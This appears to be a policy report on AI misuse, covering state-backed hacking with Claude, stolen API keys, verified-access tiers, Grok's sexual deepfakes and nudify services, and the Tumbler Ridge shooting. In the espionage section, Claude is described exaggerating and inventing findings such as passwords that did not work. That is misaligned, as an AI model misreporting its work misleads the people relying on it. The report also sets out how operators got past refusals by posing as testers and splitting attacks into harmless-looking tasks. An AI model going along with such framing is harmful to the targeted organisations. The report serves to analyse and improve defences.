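Strict filters in biology mainly affect a small group of scientists. In computer security, many people attack networks for a living with the owners' permission, which a filter cannot detect. AI companies have therefore also relied on banning accounts, checking who their users are and tracing attackers through logs. Tracing has sometimes worked well. Anthropic, for example, linked one espionage operation to two students at a Chinese university, but the only penalty it reported was a ban.

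### The same request from attackers and defenders

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusal policy from an AI security company, points out that attackers and defenders use the same standard tools. A user can easily disguise a harmful request by claiming to be testing their own system or splitting the job into parts that each look harmless.

Splitting an attack into smaller requests works because each request is ordinary. Suppose an attack takes 20 requests and a filter blocks 2 per cent of such requests. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. If the filter blocked 20 per cent, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent, but the filter would also refuse one in five requests from honest testers doing the same work.

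Irregular argues that a provider has more choices than answering or refusing, and lists five:

1. allow the request;
2. allow it, but monitor the requests or the user;
3. allow it if the user passes a check, which could be anything from a phone number to full identity verification;
4. refuse it and monitor the user;
5. refuse it.

How a provider handles a hacking request should depend partly on how harmful and how advanced the request is. Basic techniques are in textbooks, so refusing to explain them prevents little. Expert techniques are harder to find elsewhere, and most people who need them work for known organisations that can prove who they are. Irregular therefore recommends identity checks for requests above a certain level of difficulty. A provider can also consider the user's history and the timing, since help with a flaw that became public yesterday is riskier than help with one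 that was fixed on most systems years ago.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes a fuller case for identity checks. It argues that safety systems block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones because they lack trustworthy information about who is asking and why. The paper proposes that providers and outside experts sort sensitive topics into categories by field and risk, then choose a check for each category. The model would refuse ambiguous requests by default, and a user who passed a category's check would gain access to that category only. In biology, for example, the most sensitive topics might require a biosafety certificate.

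Identity checks improve on a filter that has no information about the user, but they do not solve the problem of misuse in computer security. A check can establish that someone is a professional tester, but not that the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test. An attacker may also try to split a job into requests so ordinary that they fall outside every sensitive category, and identity checks do nothing about those requests.

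### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operation had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

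Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around this by saying they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude without revealing the larger purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

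The scale of the group's activity helped expose it. At its peak, the group sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Individual requests looked routine, so the attack was easier to recognize from records of many requests than by having Claude judge each one and refuse it.

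The campaign was already under way when Anthropic detected it. Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the operation extended, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and sharing information with the authorities. Banning the first account immediately might have warned the group before investigators had found the others, but each extra day gave the attackers more time.

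Anthropic confirmed successful breaches at only a handful of the 30 targets, but the bans may have done little to keep that number low. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. A more reliable model might have broken into more networks in the same time.

Anthropic reported no arrests or charges and named no individuals. The bans ended the group's access to Claude, but there were signs that the operators had passed their access to some victims' networks on to other teams, which could carry on without Claude. The group had also relied mostly on freely available security tools, and it still had the software it had written to coordinate them. Anthropic could not tell whether the group connected that software to another company's model.

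### Where the hackers got their access

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Like the number of booter sites that police have seized, this figure measures enforcement, not how much hacking the bans prevented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives more detail on the most serious cases the company dealt with between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the hackers in those cases used hosted models through other people's accounts.

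| Operators | Scale | Identification | Use of stolen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | One alias, and a link to a known group, Midnight Blizzard | None described |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts | Several aliases | A victim's account, for about three weeks |
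| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations targeted | Two undergraduates in Hunan | None described |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Language and motive | Victims' accounts with several AI providers |
| French-speaking activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Language and motive | Stolen accounts only, for a month |

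In these cases Anthropic describes blocking the activity and sharing intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate, but no arrests.

Most of the stolen access was through API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a hosted model. A thief can sell a key or run an attack at the customer's expense. Using the key also hides the thief's identity, because the provider's records show the customer's name. The French-speaking activist rotated between stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the real owners' requests. Logging still recorded what the activist did, but an investigator would have traced it first to an innocent customer.

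Brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who sell cheap access to the models until the keys stop working. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group claimed to sell discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

The studies of street crime hardly covered this kind of displacement. The hackers could switch to another customer's account on the same service, or to another provider whose keys they had stolen. Anthropic does not say that bans led them to steal keys, and free computing would have been reason enough. But a ban is little threat to anyone with a supply of stolen keys.

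How much a ban disrupts a hacker depends on how long the provider takes to detect the hacker and how long the hacker takes to get back in. Suppose a provider takes 30 days to detect a hacker, who then takes 3 days to get a new account. Bans would lock the hacker out for 3 days in every 33, or about 9 per cent of the time. If detection took 3 days, that share would rise to 50 per cent. A hacker with a spare account ready would lose almost no time at either detection speed, so faster detection helps much more when replacement accounts are scarce.

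Anthropic found malicious hacking on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on the more capable Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards against it. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for less than three of the nine months, and Mythos had few users. The hackers also did serious damage with the weaker models. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records.

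### The turn to verified access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This is an extreme form of tiered access, since nobody outside the programme can use the model at all.

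Independent tests supported the concern. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. Mythos was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. This gives some support to restriction, because an intruder needs to exploit a flaw, while a defender can often fix one without doing so.

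OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and AISI found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI sold the model to the public with filters that kept outsiders from using its full hacking ability. But withholding Mythos was no longer enough to keep that ability scarce, because scarcity now also depended on how well OpenAI's filters worked. Some unauthorised people also reportedly got access to Mythos.

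OpenAI based its restrictions on who the user is. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. In one example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published security flaw to check that a fix works. The ordinary model declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system is affected. A vetted defender gets the demonstration. Running it against a live system requires GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a specialist version that OpenAI first offered to a small number of organisations protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI says its safeguards for vetted defenders still block malicious activity such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

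In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from the general models for approved defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of advanced security requests, and with 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0 per cent, up from 57.3 per cent for its predecessor.

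Removing the filters therefore made almost no difference to these requests, because the model was still trained to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a separate model to make verified access useful for the most specialised work. The test deliberately used the most sensitive requests, so the results are a poor guide to how often a typical defender is refused. They do show how much a professional loses by not qualifying for the top tier.

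Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had already been facing high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI also acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and Google fixed the serious one that OpenAI described in detail. One customer, the security company SpecterOps, said that the model finished in less than a day work that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but the Chrome flaw is solid evidence that restricting such a model too tightly would leave dangerous flaws unfixed.

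By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations. It had also begun to supply the models through security companies (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026), which helps organisations without their own specialists. Individuals can also be approved, so access does not depend entirely on having a large employer.

Verified accounts are an obvious target for thieves. OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a physical security key since 1 September, which makes a stolen password much less useful. It also monitors use and makes members attest that their work is authorised. But a security key does not protect against a member who lies. One of the students in Hunan had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. Someone with that background could look much like a legitimate applicant on paper.

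Restricted access has kept out at least one determined criminal. The Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says every attempt failed.

### What the safeguards are holding back

AISI has since measured what hosted models can do without their safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos beat in April. The accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that the designers did not deliberately include a way in, so the models had to find their own.

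Both of OpenAI's newer models broke in without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about the price of a year's subscription to a DDoS-for-hire service. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

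AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network also had no defenders responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate test on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges but none in the most difficult category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17 per cent of the hard challenges. Even so, a network with good security is evidently not safe from these models.

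OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August the company delayed Astra because it could not rule this out. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the "Critical" rating, and AISI said its own results supported that rating. Members of the public can therefore use a model with this ability, and they rely on OpenAI's refusals, filters and identity checks to stop others from using it against them.

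Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the test network's design, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). That is sensible even if OpenAI's safeguards hold, because no provider can filter downloadable models. In 2025, AISI measured these models as six to ten months behind the best hosted ones. Earlier in 2026, it found that the gap had narrowed, but warned that this did not predict whether downloadable models would match the later jumps.

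### Bans, arrests and the value of logs

State-backed hackers have almost no chance of being arrested, because the government that would have to arrest them is usually the one that ordered the attack, and neither Russia nor China extradites its own citizens. A ban is more certain than an arrest, but banned hackers lose only an account, which interrupts their work and hardly punishes them.

Criminals without government backing may face a greater risk of arrest. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate used aliases that investigators could follow and left details of their own servers exposed. If that person lives in France or a country that cooperates with it, the police could use a provider's records to make an arrest. The risk to the students in Hunan is harder to judge. They seem to have been gathering material of interest to the Chinese state, but Anthropic says their hands-on intrusions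 concentrated on Chinese victims, which could give the local police a reason to act. Prosecutors can take years to bring a case, so arrests may still follow even though none have been reported so far.

The best argument for logging is that records of one attack can help to block later ones, even if nobody is deterred or charged. A hacked company may never find out what an intruder looked for, but a provider's log can contain the list of targets, the operator's instructions and the AI's summary of the stolen data. Anthropic could warn organisations in the 2025 campaign because it had those records. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, has since added the campaign to a public catalogue of hacking operations that defenders use to prepare for similar ones. Anthropic also used its analysis of the 832 banned accounts to improve the classifiers that detect the most dangerous users.

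Logs are less useful against an attacker with a stolen key, and a provider has none for someone who runs a downloaded model. Logs also carry a particular risk for honest security professionals, whose conversations with a model may describe weaknesses that a client has not yet fixed. Anyone who stole those logs would learn where to attack.

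## Sexual deepfakes: image tools, platforms and criminal law

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. The people who make them are often much easier to find than the hackers Anthropic banned, many of whom hid behind aliases and stolen accounts. Many deepfake makers are teenagers whose victims go to the same school, so the threat of punishment could plausibly deter them. But punishing whoever made an image does not remove the copies other people have made.

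### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people. The Independent reports that users could ask Grok to undress someone in a photo, put them in a bikini or place them in a sexual pose. A user needed only a photo and a few words, and Grok posted the results on X.

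The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made the most detailed count. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over eleven days, and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the result: 12,995 images in the sample, or 65 per cent, were sexualised. Applied to the total, that makes

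4.6 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million images.

With a sample this large, chance could move the estimate by only about one per cent either way. The group also estimated that 23,338 of the images sexualised children. Because that figure is based on only about 101 images in the sample, chance could move it by about 20 per cent.

The New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or at least 200,000 a day. CCDH's estimate works out at about 273,000 a day but includes men and children, so the two roughly agree. Computer Weekly describes an earlier study by the research group AI Forensics, which used 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women.

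These counts do not measure how many images were illegal or made without consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests. Some of the images may show adults who had asked Grok to edit their own pictures. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok's users made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the sexualised images of children it includes may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

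Tools for undressing people in photos already existed. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading "nudify" websites together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. But people had to seek out those sites, while Grok offered something similar in an app that millions of people already used. Grok's 3 million images in eleven days can't be compared directly with the sites' traffic, because visits and images are different units and many of Grok's images showed swimwear instead of nudity. Still, the figure suggests that many people will make such images when it takes little effort, including many who would probably never have visited a nudify site.

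X also made the practice look acceptable. Musk had Grok make a picture of Musk in a bikini and called it "perfect", according to Techdirt, a technology blog. A joke from the platform's owner may have been enough to overcome some people's scruples. As reports of images of children spread, Musk warned that people who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences".

### How X limited the feature

On 9 January 2026, X first restricted the feature to paying users. The capability remained, but the change probably put off casual users, and it linked many remaining users to a payment method that investigators could trace. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on editing images of people to undress them.

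It is unclear how many images these steps prevented. CCDH's count covers eleven days that ended just as X introduced the first limit, so it gives a good picture of the feature without restrictions but doesn't cover what happened afterward.

Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people despite the restrictions, even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This was a serious safeguard failure because the users had stated the harm, so the requests were not dual-use. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

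X was also slow to delete existing images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could open it.

Grok is a hosted model, and Musk controlled both the model and the website where the images appeared. Few companies are in a better position to restrict a capability. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. If that is right, the episode is better evidence of xAI's priorities than of how well image filters can work.

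### Investigations of X and xAI

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before X added the technical restrictions. The timing suggests that the threat of being held accountable by regulators helped persuade X to restrict its users, though X was also facing public outrage in many countries.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated on 14 October, lists no findings after nine months of investigation. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It had also discovered that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, which X fixed when Ofcom raised it.

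If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. Before any of this, it has to issue provisional findings and let X respond.

According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover images made in a private exchange with a chatbot. If a user switches from Grok on X to Grok's own app, Ofcom therefore cannot investigate the making of the image.

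The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had announced no outcome by early December 2026. The duty to assess risks evidently does little if a company can leave out its riskiest product, and Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published by then assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

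In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026 and ordered xAI by letter to stop producing such images. Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology. In July xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Techdirt, which is critical of Grok, thinks xAI has a good case because the law's wording is far too broad.

### What the criminal law covers

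American, British and South Korean laws each punish a different set of acts. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone online without their consent, whether the image is real or computer-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The law also covers threats to publish, but not making an image and keeping it private. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which probably excludes many of Grok's bikini pictures.

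Britain began by making it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. Since February 2026, it has also been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. Typing the request can therefore be an offence even if nobody else sees the image.

South Korea's law has the widest reach. In September 2024, after reports of large chat groups where people traded fake sexual images of classmates and colleagues, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or view such images, punishable by up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years and removed the need to prove that the maker meant to distribute them.

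Wider offences let the police act before an image has spread, but less public acts are harder to detect. A classmate may report a picture in a group chat, but others may never learn of a picture kept on one person's phone unless the company whose tool made it keeps records. A law against making images therefore relies on those companies' records.

Those records have already led to some arrests. Techdirt reports that American police have arrested several people for using Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house for such reports. Users who posted their requests to Grok publicly left evidence under their own accounts. xAI has also sued a user over such images and faces lawsuits over its own role.

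Federal cases under the Take It Down Act are still few. An Ohio man became the first person convicted under it in April 2026.

### Deterrence or better recording?

South Korea has the longest run of police figures. Police recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. The number of suspects they caught rose from 120 to 682, and 548 of the 682 (80 per cent) were teenagers. In the twelve months from November 2024, with the new law in force, police recorded 1,553 cases.

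A rise in recorded cases does not mean that the law failed, because police record only the offences that somebody reports or detects, and that share can grow while offending falls. If offences fell from 10,000 to 8,000 a year while the share recorded rose from 2 to 12 per cent, recorded cases would rise from 200 to 960.

South Korean police recorded 297 sexual deepfake cases in the first seven months of 2024, or about 42 a month. Public alarm and a special police campaign began in August, and the monthly average for the rest of the year was about 181. Most of that rise probably came from more victims reporting and more officers looking for cases. The law also made it an offence to watch or possess sexual deepfakes, which adds cases that police would not have counted before.

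The figures therefore neither show deterrence nor rule it out. They do show that police can often identify suspects. Police caught about 57 suspects for every 100 cases in 2024, a high rate for an online crime, though down from 67 the year before.

Repeated surveys that ask people whether anyone has made a sexual deepfake of them would be a better test, because the answers do not depend on whether victims went to the police. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) cites a survey for UNICEF, which found that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said they had been targets. In some of those countries, one child in 25 said so. A second round with the same questions could show a trend, which a single survey cannot.

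The closest thing to a test of the American law gave discouraging results. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down bill on 28 April 2025, when the president had already indicated support for it. Within a week MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sharing sexual deepfakes, shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) concludes that deepfake pornography withstood both events. Their effects are hard to separate because they happened so close together, and nobody had yet been convicted under the law. The study therefore tests the effect of announcing a penalty, and earlier research on deterrence gives little reason to expect much from that.

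Young offenders may still respond to a higher chance of getting caught. If Nagin is right about severity, South Korea's longer maximum sentences probably matter less than its arrests. A teenager who has made one image of a classmate is also closer to the first-time offenders in the Danish DNA study, who responded most strongly, than to a professional criminal. A quick visit from the police might be enough to deter them.

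Punishing teenagers can also do lasting harm, because a conviction for something they did at 14 can follow them into adult life. Of the 548 teenagers South Korean police caught in 2024, 104 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment there. For them, an image tool's refusal that explains the law, or a warning at school, may be the only deterrent.

### Action against nudify services

Besides prosecuting users, another option is to act against the companies that sell, advertise or support nudify services. This resembles the police action against booters, since a dedicated nudify service has almost no legitimate users to inconvenience. In February 2026, a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban on such services, saying they serve "no good purpose". One of them, Thorn, rarely asks for a ban on any technology.

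San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024 and later added others. By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants, settled with two and expected default judgments against at least three others that had not responded. Eleven sites had shut down, at least in California. But the operators hide their ownership, and the city was still trying to serve one defendant eighteen months after it first sued.

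Traffic did not fall. Indicator, which reports on digital deception, found that visits to the ten leading sites on its list were 4 per cent higher in October 2025 than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits to its main address that month, more than twice its monthly average for the previous December to May. A year later, the German research organisation Agora Digitale Transformation counted more than 38 million visits to ten leading sites. That figure is hard to reconcile with a decline, but it does not prove that traffic nearly quadrupled, because the two organisations' lists and methods may differ.

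The services also adapted to enforcement. The research company Graphika tracked them from August 2025 to March 2026 for its report *Don't Look at This Photograph*, and describes them as "tenacious and adaptive" despite regulation and moderation. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, likewise found that some services had closed but the trade had survived.

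App stores have had more success, at least against apps that are open about their purpose. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's store aimed specifically at making nude images, but a Google search immediately led to pages that listed and promoted websites for doing so. Some apps get into the stores under another description. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* identified a face-swapping app that Google had rated as suitable for everyone. Google deleted it and two others after Indicator got in touch, which suggests that Google could have found them itself.

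Advertising is another place to intervene. Indicator found more than 25,000 adverts for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. Removing these adverts would mainly hurt smaller services, because the most popular ones get their customers through adult websites and have many returning users. The larger services depend more on technical suppliers. Five of the ten sites Indicator tracked used the internet company Cloudflare, and six let people log in with a Google account.

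Refusing to process payments might have a larger effect. When PayPal cut off the booter vDOS, few of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. Many nudify customers are probably no more committed than vDOS's were, especially teenagers, who may not know how to pay with cryptocurrency. But a service that loses one payment company can look for another, so a refusal by a single company would probably achieve much less than a refusal by the main card networks.

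### The European ban

On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban applies both to systems made for this purpose and to those sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban can therefore cover a general image generator with weak safeguards. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

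This approach avoids some of the difficulty of banning a technology outright. An image editor has many legitimate uses, including swimwear advertising, and a provider can keep it on the market with reasonable safeguards. What counts as reasonable is unsettled, and Grok's record after January 2026 would be a good first test.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten sites in Agora's count were still online on the afternoon the ban began, and that the only one offline was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a law, but the exception is informative because a fine is a much greater threat to a company that a European court can reach.

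About 6 million of the 38 million visits in October came from the EU, so even perfect enforcement there would leave the sites with more than four-fifths of their traffic and probably enough income to keep running. People in Europe could also reach a blocked site by disguising their location, or run a model on their own computer. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudify tools, which puts pressure on companies with offices and revenue in Europe.

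### What victims have to do

The other half of the Take It Down Act deals with images already online. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the week it took effect. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to report a platform to the agency if it ignores their request.

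The law does not help victims until they find the image. They must then file a request with each platform that carries it, wait up to two days, check whether the image is gone, and complain to the FTC if it is not. Even after a platform removes the image, someone may upload it again the next week.

Removing individual images by a deadline also cannot keep up with a tool that makes them automatically. CCDH estimated that Grok's users made about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, they would have made about 547,000 more in the 48 hours allowed for removing one.

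Victims also have difficulty getting compensation because, according to Chiu, it is almost impossible to determine which website made a particular image. A victim at a school may well know who made the picture but be unable to prove which company's tool produced it, so the company avoids any claim. A watermark naming the tool would help, but an operator who profits from abuse has no reason to add one.

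Britain plans to take some of this work off victims. According to Digital Watch, ministers want every platform to remove an image after a single report. Platforms would use hash-matching, which reduces an image to a short code so that software can recognise later uploads of it. Internet providers would receive guidance on blocking websites that refuse to comply. In September 2026 Ofcom told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

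Hash-matching works well on a picture that someone has already reported, but it cannot recognise a new fake made from the same photograph. It also cannot reach copies saved on people's phones or sent through private messages.

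## Planned violence: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports to police

Unlike a teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate, a mass shooter who expects to die has little reason to fear arrest, so an AI company's records can prevent the attack only if somebody reads them in time. In 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had records of violent conversations with the future attacker. It banned the account but did not tell the police.

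### What OpenAI knew

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, injured about 25 other people and killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025.

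OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described how the company had handled the user's account in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not contact the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so.

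Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. She had apparently just signed up again, whereas the hackers Anthropic banned often used stolen access to get back in. According to Futurism, victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI itself gave banned users instructions for opening a new account, and that there were "no safeguards to evade".

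The ban may have made her harder to monitor, because anyone at OpenAI who read the conversations on her new account would not have known about the old ones. A provider that bans users without telling the police can lose track of the people it considers most dangerous.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The company had made its criteria more flexible because someone planning an attack may not tell a chatbot the target, the means and the timing. It had begun this work with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so some of the changes probably came before the attack. If OpenAI had then reviewed the accounts it banned under the older criteria, it might have caught this one in time.

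Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Mother Jones (2026) reports that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar. The chat records might have persuaded them to act, or the police might have filed them without acting. But a report would have given the police eight months to investigate, whereas the ban did not alert them.

### What the lawsuits allege

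According to Mother Jones, OpenAI staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold. That much is not in dispute, but the lawsuits make a more serious claim about who those leaders were and what motivated them.

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On 2 September, another 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in San Francisco. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, then overruled the investigators to protect the company's image.

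One of the complaints alleges that either Lehane or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman approved it. It makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that political and public relations concerns play no part in these decisions. His denial does not settle whether the investigators recommended a report. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

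British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced on 21 September that the province was also suing OpenAI in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The province is suing over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Earlier that month, Premier David Eby had blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

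The dispute matters for prevention as well as compensation. If OpenAI's account is right, its threshold for reporting users to police was too high, and the more flexible criteria address the problem. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators recognised the danger under the old criteria and their superiors ignored them. Better criteria would not fix that, but an outside body with the power to decide which cases to report might.

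### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI set up part of its present system after an earlier attack. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring seven people. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive called Tannerite he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. OpenAI found the conversation only after the police named him. It then created an internal channel, AutoInvestigator, to alert staff to worrying activity, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

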